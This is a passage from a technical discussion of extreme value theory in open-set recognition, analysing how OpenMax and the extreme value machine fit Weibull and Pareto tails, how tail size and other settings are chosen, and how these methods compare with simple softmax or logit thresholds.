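| Distribution of the distance | Limit of ξ | Top 2% | Top 0.1% | Top one in a million |
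|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features spread evenly over a disc | −1 | −1.01 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Gaussian, 2 features | 0 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Gaussian, many features | 0 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Log-normal (logarithm has standard deviation 1) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Distances between Gaussian features thus appear to have a distant upper bound, and log-normal distances appear to follow a power law even at tail probabilities of one in a million. Gruffaz and colleagues call their guarantee for rare errors an optimistic scenario because it requires fast convergence, which the log-normal lacks. One possible remedy is to also model how the tail approaches its limiting distribution. *Open-Set Recognition with Second-Order Extreme Value Theory*, by Steyn, de Wet and colleagues, applies such second-order results to distances that a network has learned. Their conference abstract reports better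 accuracy and robustness but gives no figures.

The share of the data used in the fit matters for the same reason. Vignotto and Engelke require η to grow with the sample while η/n shrinks to zero, and they describe shares from 0.25% to 10% as common in extreme value applications. OpenMax uses 1.6% for the tench, which is within that range, but the EVM's tail on ImageNet includes more than half of the distances, far above it.

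### What this means for OpenMax's Weibull

The ordinary Weibull distribution, unlike the reversed Weibull, has no upper bound. *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum* (2021) gives a tail index of zero and a Gumbel limit for distributions whose tails behave like exp(−Cx^κ), which include the ordinary Weibull. OpenMax fits an ordinary Weibull, so its model is Gumbel-type despite the Weibull name.

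Papers that adopt OpenMax often overlook this. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which identifies radio transmitters, argues that the Gumbel and Fréchet types suit unbounded distributions and the Weibull type suits bounded ones. It then uses FitHigh to fit an ordinary Weibull to the 20 largest distances from a class mean. But the lower bound of zero on a distance is irrelevant to the largest distances. Even if an upper bound determined the type, that type would be the reversed Weibull.

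Finding an upper bound is also uninformative, because the distances always have one. Pixel values are bounded, so a fixed network can only produce bounded logits, and the distances between them are bounded too. The bound may be too far out to affect a realistic sample. For example, a normal distribution cut off at ten standard deviations has ξ = −1 in the limit, but a realistic sample from it would look the same as one from an ordinary normal distribution.

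The better defence of the ordinary Weibull is that it includes the exponential (κ = 1) and also allows thinner tails (κ > 1) and thicker ones (κ < 1). It can't represent a ceiling or a power law. If three tails have exceedances that all average 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 5 is 2.2% with ξ = 0.3, 0.7% with an exponential tail, and zero with ξ = −0.3, where the ceiling is 4.3 above the threshold. The corresponding values of F are 0.978, 0.993 and 1, which have almost the same effect on OpenMax's logits. But the differences would matter to a developer who wants to promise a false rejection rate of one in 100,000.

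The fitted κ indicates the type of tail only if the shift τ is at the threshold. In the earlier table of eight distances, moving the shift from 0 to 10.1 changed κ from 7.7 to 1.1. A developer who saw only the 7.7 might conclude that the tail is very thin, when the exceedances are almost perfectly exponential.

### Why a lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee a Weibull

The EVM fits the smallest distances to other classes, for which the Weibull is one possible limiting distribution. Rudd and colleagues infer that the limit is Weibull because distances cannot be negative, but data with a lower bound can have a limiting distribution without one.

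Distances cannot fall below zero, but their minimum can still have a limit of Gumbel type, which has no bound. The mirror image of the earlier counterexample for bounded scores shows this, with P(D ≤ x) = exp(1 − 1/x) for x between 0 and 1. The distance D can come as close to zero as one likes, but very small values are extremely rare. Among 1,000 draws, the smallest is typically near 0.126 and varies by about 0.016, so zero lies about eight of these units below it. Among a million draws, the unit is smaller and zero lies about 15 units below the typical minimum. In the theorem, the minimum is measured in these units, so zero moves infinitely far away as the sample grows. Erol and colleagues state the same principle for cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1 but may still have a Gumbel-type tail.

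A Weibull limit requires P(D ≤ x) to behave like a power of x near the lower endpoint. This holds when the other classes have a positive, continuous density at the training example, which means the classes overlap there, but networks are trained to prevent such overlap.

Vignotto and Engelke object to the EVM's endpoint of zero. They argue that if two classes are perfectly separated, the distance between their members has a positive minimum, and the Weibull's shift should equal that minimum. They add that the assumption is hard to verify from data.

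The effect on the fit can be small, however, because κ makes up for the wrong shift. Take the five margins from the earlier cat example and add a gap of 5 to each, which gives 5.8, 6.3, 6.8, 7.2 and 7.7. With τ = 5, the parameters are the same as before, κ ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 2. With τ = 0, they are κ ≈ 11.6 and λ ≈ 7.1, but the probabilities of inclusion are similar:

| Distance d | Ψ with τ = 0 | Ψ with τ = 5 |
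|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Vignotto and Engelke also object that the EVM relies on the theorem for maxima, although a fit to the η smallest distances calls for the exceedance theorem. Rudd and colleagues mention the exceedance theorem only in a footnote.

The two theorems give different curves. If the endpoint is zero and u is the distance to the next neighbour after the η nearest, the exceedance theorem gives a power law:

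P(D ≤ d | D ≤ u) = (d/u)^(−1/ξ)

The Weibull function 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ) behaves like a power of d near zero, but it leaves some probability beyond u, where the power law has already reached 1. To see what this does to the fit, suppose the η distances follow the power law exactly. Then x = (d/u)^(−1/ξ) is uniform between 0 and 1. For a large η, the maximum likelihood equation for the Weibull's shape reduces to

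1/c + 1/(c + 1) = 1

where c is the fitted κ divided by the correct exponent −1/ξ. The solution is c = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. The fit therefore overestimates the exponent by 62%, and a larger η doesn't help. It also underestimates how often other classes come very close. The nearest 1% of the distances get a fitted probability of only 0.15%.

The same objection applies to OpenMax, which also fits the η most extreme values, but it is less serious there because the exceedance theorem gives an exponential distribution when ξ = 0, and the Weibull family includes the exponential.

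### The tail index of nearest-neighbour distances

For the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours, the tail index follows from the earlier volume argument. Let x₀ be a point where the training data have a positive, continuous density. The chance that a random training point lies within a small radius δ of x₀ grows like δ^p, so of the points within a slightly larger radius u, a share of about (δ/u)^p also lie within δ. The exceedance theorem gives (δ/u)^(−1/ξ) for the same share. The exponents have to agree, which gives Vignotto and Engelke's result:

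ξ = −1/p

With 10 features, ξ is −0.1, but with 512 it is −0.002, almost the same as the Gumbel value of zero. The table shows what this means for the distances. Its last column assumes 1,000 training points spread evenly over a ball centred on x₀.

| Features p | ξ | Nearest distance as a share of the 20th nearest | Nearest distance as a share of the ball's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
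| 10 | −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 512 | −0.002 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The derivation assumes that the density is nearly constant between x₀ and its neighbours. With two features, the nearest neighbour is close enough for this to be plausible. With 512 features, even the nearest of 1,000 points lies almost at the edge of the data, so the region that the formula describes contains no observations. A million points would reduce the last entry only to 0.973.

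Deep features may be easier to handle than their number suggests, because they rarely vary in every direction. If 512 features vary in only ten independent directions near x₀, the relevant dimension is ten and ξ is −0.1. The GPD classifier would still multiply its estimate by 512 and get about −51 instead of −1. This does no harm, because the classifier sets its threshold from the training examples' estimates, which it also multiplies by 512.

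Vignotto and Engelke prove that their estimate of ξ tends to zero for a point outside the data. In their simulation with two features, the estimates are close to −0.5 for known test points and much closer to zero for unknown ones, which agrees with both results. With 512 independent features, the values for points inside and outside the data would differ by only 0.002.

### Tail indices measured in learned representations

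Erol and colleagues studied contrastive encoders, networks that learn to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to other images. They pooled the cosine similarities between different images from an encoder with fixed weights and fitted a GPD to the highest ones, which gave a tail index of −0.39. On a quantile plot, this fit matched the data closely, while the Gumbel-type fit was too high in the upper tail and predicted similarities above 1, the maximum possible.

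For features of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. If P(D ≤ δ) grows like δ^m, the tail index of the similarity is −2/m instead of −1/m. An index of −0.39 would correspond to about 5 dimensions (m ≈ 5), far fewer than the number of features in such encoders. This estimate is rough because it pools similarities from many images with different surroundings.

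The pooled result doesn't hold for every image. Erol and colleagues also tested how well two models, one of Gumbel type and one with an endpoint, predict which image in a batch is a given image's partner. The best mixture of the two gave the endpoint model a weight between 0.33 and 0.50 across three image collections and two network sizes. They conclude that some images have a tail with an endpoint, while others have a Gumbel-type tail or an ambiguous one.

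Meivar and Avidan fitted a separate GPD to each query's 200 or so highest similarities among five million irrelevant images. Among large image encoders, the median tail index was −0.14 for DINOv2, −0.11 for DINOv3, −0.09 for PE-core, and −0.06 for both SigLIP and SigLIP2. These values are much closer to zero than −0.39. If the similarities were normally distributed, a fit this far into the tail would give about −0.05, so the two SigLIP results are consistent with a Gumbel-type limit.

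Without a constraint, between 10% and 30% of these fits had a positive ξ, which is impossible in the limit for a quantity with an upper bound. Meivar and Avidan therefore refit those queries with ξ = 0. Chance alone should produce some positive values, since the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√η, or roughly 0.06 for 200 values. If every query had the median ξ, chance would produce positive values in about 18% of queries for SigLIP and 1% for DINOv2. The actual shares were 29% and 10%, so the tails probably differ between queries.

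| Study | Values in the fit | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues | Highest similarities between different images, pooled | −0.39 |
| Meivar and Avidan | Highest similarities to one query | Medians from −0.14 to −0.06 |
| Vignotto and Engelke | Smallest distances to known points, simulated with p = 2 | Near −0.5 |

All three studies measured how close examples come to each other. This is relevant to the EVM and the GPD classifier, though the EVM leaves out images of the same class and the other studies do not. OpenMax is fitted to the examples furthest from a class mean, so the indices in the table don't transfer to it. A class can have a sharp limit on how similar two images get and still have a long tail of odd examples. To find the tail index for OpenMax, a developer has to measure it on the distances from the class means.

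### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares the sorted exceedances with the values that the fitted distribution predicts for them. For an exponential tail, the i-th smallest of η exceedances has an expected value equal to the mean exceedance times

1/η + 1/(η − 1) + … + 1/(η − i + 1)

The next table applies this to the eight earlier distances, with a threshold of 10, and to two invented tails with the same mean of 1.86.

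| Rank | Expected | Earlier distances | Tail with a ceiling | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.27 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5.06 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

With the expected values on the horizontal axis, the earlier distances lie on the diagonal. The tail with a ceiling starts above the diagonal and flattens below it. The heavy tail runs below the diagonal, then rises sharply at the end.

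The largest exceedance varies a lot, so one stray point is weak evidence of a poor fit. Among eight exponential exceedances with this mean, the largest has a standard deviation of about 2.3. With 1,000 classes, some plots will also look bad by chance. Dividing each class's exceedances by their mean and plotting all the classes together makes the overall fit much easier to judge, although it can hide a few classes with unusual tails.

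### Stability across thresholds

If exceedances over u follow a GPD, exceedances over any higher threshold follow one with the same ξ, so the developer can fit ξ at a series of thresholds and look for a range where it stays level. If ξ keeps drifting as the threshold rises, the limit is not yet a good approximation, as with the log-normal. A sudden jump suggests the tail contains a separate group, such as mislabelled images.

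The mean excess plot is a simpler check that needs no fitting. For each threshold u, it shows the average amount by which values above u exceed it. For a GPD, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is level for an exponential tail, falls if the tail has an upper limit, and rises for a power law. With ξ = −0.39, the slope is −0.28. *C2AE* (2019), an open-set method based on autoencoders, uses the mean excess to choose the threshold for its GPD fit.

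Both plots need more data than OpenMax usually puts into one fit. With η = 20 and a true ξ of zero, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.22, so a single class could easily give an estimate of −0.39 or 0.39. With 200 values, the standard error would be 0.07.

Results that stay stable across thresholds are weaker evidence that extreme value theory applies than a stable ξ. Meivar and Avidan varied their threshold between the 90th and 99th percentile of the scores they had kept, and the average error of their predicted search accuracy stayed between 0.006 and 0.009. This shows that the choice of threshold in that range matters little for their application, but errors in the individual tails may cancel out in the average.

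### Observed and predicted rejection

The most direct check is to compare the share of held-out known inputs beyond a given distance with the share the fit predicts. This comparison tests the numbers the system will use and also detects differences between training and new images.

*PRIVET* (2025), which looks for generated data that lie too close to real training data, makes this check for nearest-neighbour distances in image, tabular and genetic data. It removes exact duplicates and holds out part of the data (20% for the images and tables). It then fits a Weibull and a Gumbel distribution and keeps the one with the smaller error. If the fitted curve gives a probability q to distances below some value, the number of the M held-out examples with distances below that value should follow a binomial distribution with parameters M and q. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution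 form a band around the prediction.

For OpenMax, suppose each class has 1,000 training distances and η = 20. The predicted share of known inputs beyond a distance with fitted value F is then 0.02·(1 − F). With 5,000 held-out images across all classes, the check might look like this, where the last two columns are invented examples of failure:

| Distance at which F equals | Predicted count beyond it | 95% band | Training distances too short | Tail heavier than the fit |
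|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of the tail) | 100 | 81 to 120 | 300 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37 to 64 | 155 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 to 10 | 17 | 16 |

If the counts are about three times the prediction throughout the tail, the network probably fits its training images better than new ones, and the developer should refit the Weibull to distances from held-out images that aren't used in the check. If the counts match the prediction at the start of the tail and exceed it only further out, the Weibull's tail is too thin.

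The band assumes that the fitted curves are exact, so a small excess may come from estimation error. The last row also shows that 5,000 images can only loosely check a predicted rate of 0.1%, because the band runs from a fifth of the prediction to twice the prediction. At a predicted rate of one in a million, there is nothing to count, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

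### Where the unknown inputs fall

If the distances pass all these checks, we know how often the system will reject known inputs, but not how often it will accept unknown ones. For the earlier dog class, a limit at distance 13 rejects about 0.3% of dogs. If every truck that the network labels "dog" lies at distance 30, the same limit rejects all of them, but if the network places wolves exactly where it places dogs, it rejects only about 0.3% of the wolves.

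The dog distances, the fit, the quantile plot and the count of held-out rejections are the same in both cases. More dogs would make the estimate of the 0.3% more precise but would provide no information about wolves. Vignotto and Engelke object to tuning a method on known classes that stand in for unknown ones for this reason. The developer has to assume that inputs unlike any of the known unknown examples lie further from the class mean than known inputs do.

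## Choosing the tail size and the other settings

Extreme value theory determines which curve to fit but not how many distances to include. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge this for the extreme value machine (EVM) and choose the number of distances, η, by validation. If η is too small, the fit changes a lot between sets of training images. If it is too large, the Weibull describes ordinary members of the class instead of unusual ones. In OpenMax, η also affects how many known inputs the system rejects, in a way that is easy to calculate.

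### Tail size and the rejection of known inputs

Suppose a class has n training distances and new images of the class have similar ones. A new image then lies beyond the start of the tail with a probability of about η/n. If the Weibull fits the tail well, the values of F for images beyond that point are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share 1 − q of them exceed q. Multiplying the two gives

share of known inputs with F above q ≈ (η/n)(1 − q)

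The next table applies this to n = 1,000. The last column shows how precisely the data determine the shape κ. For a fixed shift, the standard error of κ is about 0.78κ/√η.

| η | Known inputs with F above 0.5 | With F above 0.95 | F of the median known input | Standard error of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 17% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% | 0 | 8% |
| 250 | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0 | 5% |
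| 750 | 37.5% | 3.75% | 0.33 | 3% |

Raising η from 20 to 750 makes the estimate of κ about six times as precise, but it also raises the share of known inputs with F above 0.5 from 1% to 37.5%. With α = 1 and a weight of 1, OpenMax rejects every such input whose top logit is at least twice the second-highest. The added precision also helps little if no single Weibull fits both the outliers and the ordinary members of the class.

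Because the formula depends on η/n, using the same η for every class gives a high F to a larger share of known inputs in small classes. With η = 20, the share with F above 0.5 is 10% for a class of 100 examples and 0.5% for a class of 2,000. Using a fixed percentage of each class avoids this, but 2% of 100 examples is only two distances, too few for a fit. A developer with very unequal classes therefore needs both a percentage and a minimum number of distances.

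The tail size η matters more in OpenMax than it would in a system that rejected inputs by a threshold on F alone, because OpenMax uses F to change the logits. With a threshold alone, a tail of 20 with q = 0.5 and a tail of 100 with q = 0.9 both reject 1% of known inputs, and they do so at the same distance if both fits are accurate. In OpenMax, with η = 20, F is zero for 98% of the class, so distance from the class mean has no effect on those inputs' scores. With η = 750, the fit covers much more than the tail, and distance affects the scores of three quarters of the class. The larger η can therefore rank inputs better if distance separates known from unknown inputs better than the logits do.

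### Bendale and Boult's tests

Bendale and Boult tried tail sizes (η) from 10 to 50 on ImageNet with AlexNet. As η increased, OpenMax rejected more images of unknown classes and more fooling images, but also more images of known classes. The F-measure was highest at η = 20 and fell at larger values.

For the tench, which has 1,224 distances, the formula gives 0.8% of them an F above 0.5 at η = 20 and 2.0% at η = 50. Both shares are small, but new images probably lie further out than the training images, so a larger share of them should have F above 0.5. A longer tail can also raise F for the runner-up classes, which increases the unknown logit.

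The best η also depends on the mix of images. In the main experiment, three in eight images were unknown or fooling images, which favors a system that rejects many images. With fewer unknown and fooling images, a smaller η might have performed best.

It isn't entirely clear which images were used to choose η. The main paper describes repeated estimates on a small held-out set, but the supplement justifies η = 20 with F-measure curves for validation, fooling and unknown images, the same three groups as in the main test. If the images were also the same, the choice slightly favours OpenMax.

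OpenMax worked best when it revised α = 10 classes. Smaller values lowered the F-measure and larger ones brought almost no gain, which Bendale and Boult attribute to the very small logits of the lower-ranked classes. The weights may also contribute. With the weight as printed in the paper, (α − i)/α, the top class can lose at most 80% of its logit when α = 5, 90% when α = 10 and 95% when α = 20. Raising α therefore also allows a larger reduction in the top class's logit, but the increase gets smaller as α grows. Raising α further could still do harm in a network with large runner-up logits.

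### Values tuned on newer networks

Van den Bergh and colleagues tuned OpenMax separately for networks trained in five different ways. They measured cosine distances between deep features and multiplied the training distances by a constant m before fitting. Their grid had seven tail sizes from 10 to 1,000, five values of α from 1 to 10 and four values of m from 1.5 to 2.3. They kept whichever of the 140 combinations had the highest AUOSCR on validation data.

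Three of their test protocols use ImageNet classes. The known classes become more similar to the other classes from the first protocol to the third. Each cell in the table lists η, α and m in that order.

| Training | First protocol | Second protocol | Third protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual softmax loss | 750, 5, 2.3 | 750, 5, 2.3 | 100, 2, 2 |
| ARPL, which learns a point representing everything outside each class | 750, 5, 2.3 | 750, 3, 2.3 | 10, 2, 2.3 |
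| An extra class for known unknown examples | 750, 5, 1.7 | 750, 3, 2.3 | 100, 5, 2 |
| Outlier exposure, which evens out the probabilities of known unknown examples | 10, 3, 1.7 | 10, 2, 1.5 | 10, 2, 2.3 |
| Objectosphere, which also shrinks their features | 10, 10, 2.3 | 10, 5, 2.3 | 10, 10, 2 |

ImageNet has about 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class. A tail of 750 therefore covers 58% to 75% of a class, or more if the network misclassifies some of its images. This is far above the 10% that Vignotto and Engelke give as the upper end of common practice. The Weibull may still be a useful curve for most of the class's distances, but the limit theorems no longer justify choosing it.

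These values of η can't be judged without m. An input at distance d gets the F that the fit without a multiplier would give to an input at d/m, so a large m cancels much of the strictness of a large η. By how much depends on the distribution of the distances. If they are exponential, the multiplier turns a share s of known inputs beyond some value of F into s^m. If their tail is thinner and falls like exp(−d²), the share becomes s^(m²). For n = 1,000, three of the tuned combinations work out as follows:

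| η | m | F above 0.5 without the multiplier | With it, exponential distances | With it, thinner tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2.3 | 37.5% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.0007% |

With the thinner tail, η = 750 and m = 2.3 are about as strict as η = 11 without a multiplier. Using η = 750 without the multiplier would produce a very different system. The grid didn't include m = 1, so the results don't show which η would suit OpenMax in its original form. The largest multiplier performed best in nine of the 15 cases, which suggests that larger ones might have done better.

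The last row of the table also suggests why η = 10 performed best for outlier exposure and objectosphere. It is the smallest tail size in the grid, and with a multiplier of at least 1.5 it keeps F below 0.5 for nearly all known inputs. The search may have found the setting at which OpenMax interferes least. For these two losses, OpenMax's AUOSCR stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the maximum softmax probability's on all three protocols.

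In small-scale tests, the best tail size can vary widely from trial to trial. In CIFAR+10, a network is trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown inputs come from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues ran five trials with different random classes. With cross-entropy training, the best tail sizes were 100, 100, 250, 10 and 100. These are plausible tails, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the sizes are between 0.2% and 5% of that.

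The best η varied by a factor of 25 between trials, even though only the choice of classes changed. Either the right tail size depends on the classes, or η affects AUOSCR so little that the best value is a matter of chance. A developer can tell which by comparing the scores of all the combinations of settings, not just the winning values. If many combinations score about the same, an η from the middle of their range is safer than the one that scored highest.

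The number of known classes limits α. With four known classes, the search chose α between 1 and 3, and always chose 1 for networks with an extra class. With the printed weights, α = 1 would disable the revision. But OpenMax slightly changed those networks' accuracy on known classes when there were 50 unknown classes, so the code evidently gave the top class a weight above zero. A tuned α is therefore useful only with the weights that the code applies.

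### Sensitivity in other methods

Changing η has little effect on MetaMax, which fits the highest logits of the wrong classes. When Lyu and colleagues varied η from 2 to 30 on CIFAR-10, the F-measure stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114, and AUROC between 0.9387 and 0.9388.

This is reassuring for a developer who has to pick a value, but it also raises doubts about the fit. Two values give little information about the shape and scale of a tail, yet a Weibull fitted to them did as well as one fitted to 30. The exact curve therefore seems to matter little here, and a fixed limit on the runner-up logits might work as well. The test also covers only short tails. With six known classes, each fit can draw on up to 25,000 logits, and 30 is 0.12% of that, so the test doesn't show what happens when ordinary values enter the fit.

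The EVM is much more sensitive. Rudd and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the variation in its performance to η, while the number of averaged examples k and the coverage threshold ς have only slight effects.

η also works in the opposite direction in the EVM. OpenMax fits the largest distances within a class, so a longer tail starts closer to the mean and makes the system stricter. The EVM fits the smallest distances to other classes, so a longer tail adds neighbours that are further away, which widens the accepted region. Take the earlier cat, whose nearest neighbours from other classes are at distances 1.6, 2.6, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.4, and suppose the next three are at 6.4, 7.2 and 8.0:

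| η | λ | κ | Probability of inclusion at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.65 |

With θ = 0.3, the query at distance 2 is unknown for η = 3 and a cat for the other two.

Rudd and colleagues settled on η = 75 for the letters dataset, which is 0.5% of its training set, and η = 33,998 for ImageNet, which is about half of its training set. The ImageNet value surprised them, and they argue that the share of the data is probably the wrong measure, because a class can have boundaries in more directions when the space has more dimensions. They calculate that dividing η by the number of features and the number of classes gives 0.17 for both datasets.

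A developer could calculate η without a search if this ratio held generally, but two datasets are little evidence that it does. The match also depends on how one counts the classes. For ImageNet, the calculation uses the 50 known classes of the first stage. For the letters, it gives a value close to 0.17 only with all 26 classes, although just 15 are known in each run of the open-set test. With 15 classes, the result is 0.31.

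In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use η to trade accuracy on known classes against accuracy on unknown ones. Their system identifies drones by their radio signals, with 20 known and five unknown signal types. It builds on G-OpenMax, which adds synthetic unknown examples to OpenMax, but keeps the feature layers fixed when retraining the classifier. They describe η as the only setting they tune, and choose the value that balances the two accuracies on validation data.

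The resulting system labels 95.1% of known signals correctly and rejects 96.1% of unknown ones. Without rejection, its accuracy on known signals is 99.4%, so rejection lowers that accuracy by about four percentage points. Whether the two rates should be balanced depends on how common unknown drones are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one signal in 1,000 came from an unknown drone, the system would mislabel or wrongly reject about 49 of the other 999.

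### Holding out known classes

All these searches need some examples that the system should reject, and the unknown classes of the final test can't supply them without spoiling the test. Cross-class validation takes them from the known classes:

1. Divide the known classes into groups, for example three.
2. Leave out one group, train on the others and fit the Weibulls for each candidate setting.
3. Test on new images of all the known classes, counting those of the omitted group as unknown.
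4. Repeat with each of the other groups left out, and average the scores.
5. Pick the setting with the best average and refit with all the classes.

To choose the tail size η and k, Rudd and colleagues split the first 50 ImageNet classes into three groups. An automated search tried 50 combinations, with η between 100 and 32,000 and k between 1 and 10. Each round used only two thirds of the classes, so they multiplied the selected values by 1.5 for the final model, which could put η above the largest value searched. OpenMax doesn't need this correction, because each of its fits uses distances from a single class.

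For a deep network, step 2 requires training a new network for each group. If the network has already learned to recognize the omitted classes, its features separate them from the rest, and rejecting them looks easier than rejecting new classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch to rule out this leak from pre-training. Training large networks this way may take too much compute.

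The method assumes that unknown classes differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other. Suppose the known classes are 20 breeds of dog and the unknown inputs are trucks. Rejecting an omitted breed is much harder than rejecting a truck, so validation selects strict settings that reject many dogs for no benefit. If the known classes are cats, trucks and ships and the unknown inputs are lynxes, validation is too easy and the settings may be too lenient. Large differences in the best setting between groups suggest that the result depends on which classes the developer left out.

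### Using known unknown examples

A developer who has examples from other classes can tune the settings on a mixture of those examples and held-out known inputs, without training extra networks. Bendale and Boult recommend this for OpenMax. They see it as a way to set the overall sensitivity, since no experiment can optimize a system for every possible unknown class.

Van den Bergh and colleagues also needed examples of unknown classes in their search, since AUOSCR can't be computed from known inputs alone. Comparisons with the maximum softmax probability should take this into account, because that method has no settings apart from its threshold.

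This approach assumes that the collected examples resemble the unknown inputs the system will meet. One check is to split them by class, tune on one half and test on the other. If the system accepts far more of the second half than of the first, the settings suit the tuning examples but not unknown inputs in general. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie outside it.

### Fixing the rate of false rejections

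The third option needs no examples of other classes. The developer sets the share of known inputs that the system may wrongly reject and uses the formula to find a starting value for η. With a limit of 1%, n = 1,000 and rejection at F above 0.5, the formula gives η = 20. Bendale and Boult mention a similar rule for a plain threshold on F, under which 90% of the training data should have almost no chance of rejection. Since F is near zero only before the tail starts, the tail can contain at most 10% of the class, or 100 to 130 images for most ImageNet classes.

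The formula covers only the fit for the correct class. In OpenMax, the runner-up classes and ε also cause rejections, so the developer has to run the complete system on held-out known inputs and count how many it rejects. If it rejects too many, lowering η, lowering α or raising m will usually help.

Different combinations of settings can give the same rate, so the developer needs another criterion, such as stability, to choose between them. To check stability, the developer can refit each class on random samples of its training images and compare the distances at which F reaches 0.5. η is too small if these distances vary widely, and too large if the median held-out input has an F well above zero.

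Another criterion is how well the curve fits. Song, Fang and colleagues (*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, 2026) use it in document search, where the low similarity scores of irrelevant documents form the tail. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to tails of different lengths and choose the length with the smallest gap between the curve and the data. They require at least five scores, because smaller samples give degenerate fits, and they note that scores of relevant documents distort the fit when the tail is too long. For OpenMax, the same procedure would find the tail size with the best fit, which is not necessarily the one that gives the best rejection.

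Fixing the false rejection rate assumes only that future known inputs resemble the held-out ones. If the known inputs change, for instance because of a new camera, the system rejects a larger share of inputs, and anyone who checks a sample of the rejected ones will find known objects. Accepting too many unknown inputs is harder to notice because the system labels them as known classes. To find them, someone also has to check a sample of the accepted inputs.

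## Comparing Weibull-fitted rejection with simple thresholds

OpenMax needs a stored mean and a Weibull fit for every class, plus several settings. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the maximum logit needs none of this. The extra work is justified only if OpenMax rejects unknown inputs better on the same network, and papers that introduce new methods often don't test this. For example, the AUROC table of Lyu and colleagues compares MetaMax with nine other methods, but not with OpenMax, MSP or the maximum logit.

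### What a fair test needs

All the methods should run on the same trained network, because otherwise a new method on a newer network can beat an old baseline without contributing anything itself. Vaze and colleagues found that a network's ability to reject unknown classes is highly correlated with its accuracy on the known ones, across architectures and training losses. When they trained the classifier better, thresholding the maximum logit matched the best published results on several benchmarks. When they also improved the leading method's classifier, its results differed only marginally from those of the maximum logit.

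Comparisons should also use the same validation data for every method and report how much each one was tuned. Van den Bergh and colleagues searched 140 combinations of OpenMax settings for each of 65 pairings of training method and data split, a total of 9,100 evaluations, while MSP and the maximum logit needed no tuning.

Searching all 140 settings takes less computing than that number suggests. The search uses stored features without retraining the network, and α doesn't affect the Weibull fits, so each class needs at most 28 fits (seven tail sizes times four multipliers). The need for example images from other classes is a greater drawback. Choosing among 140 settings also tunes OpenMax to those images, which helps if the unknown inputs resemble them and may do harm if they don't.

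### What a fitted distribution can change

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, doesn't change it. AUOSCR also stays the same if the predicted classes don't change. With the new scores, a threshold of g(θ) accepts the same inputs that θ did before.

PostMax divides the logit by the feature length, then applies one generalized Pareto distribution to all classes. Applying the same distribution to every class doesn't change the order of the scores, so PostMax's better ranking must come from the division. A plain threshold on the divided logit would rank inputs just as well. The fitted distribution only adds an estimate of the share of known inputs that score lower, which held-out inputs can also provide unless that share is very small.

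Ties are the exception, because a fitted distribution function can be flat in places. Take the earlier class with τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 1.5, and suppose six inputs lie at these distances from its mean:

| Input | Distance | F |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 0 |
| Known | 6 | 0 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0 |
| Known | 9 | 0 |
| Known | 12 | 0.63 |
| Unknown | 14 | 0.94 |

The known input is closer in 6 of the 8 pairs, so ranking by distance gives an AUROC of 0.75. F has the same value for the unknown input at distance 8 as for three known ones. Counting each tie as half a success gives a total of 5.5 and lowers the AUROC to 0.69. With other distances, ties could raise the AUROC instead.

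Scores also tie at large distances, because F rounds to exactly 1. In single precision, the number format neural networks commonly use, this happens for this class at any distance beyond about 23. A developer can avoid these ties by using the exponent ((d − τ)/λ)^κ as the score.

In one ImageNet test by van den Bergh and colleagues, a threshold on the maximum logit could reduce the share of accepted unknown images to one in 1,000, but no threshold on the maximum softmax probability or on OpenMax could. This is probably because more than one in 1,000 unknown images had a known-class probability that rounded to 1, so even the strictest threshold accepted them.

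A separate fit for each class can change the order of inputs with different predicted classes. Inputs with the same predicted class keep their order, apart from ties. For example, an input 10 from the mean of the class above is more unusual by distance than one 9 from the mean of the earlier, tighter class (τ = 4, λ = 1), but less unusual by F, which is 0 for the first input and 0.99999 for the second.

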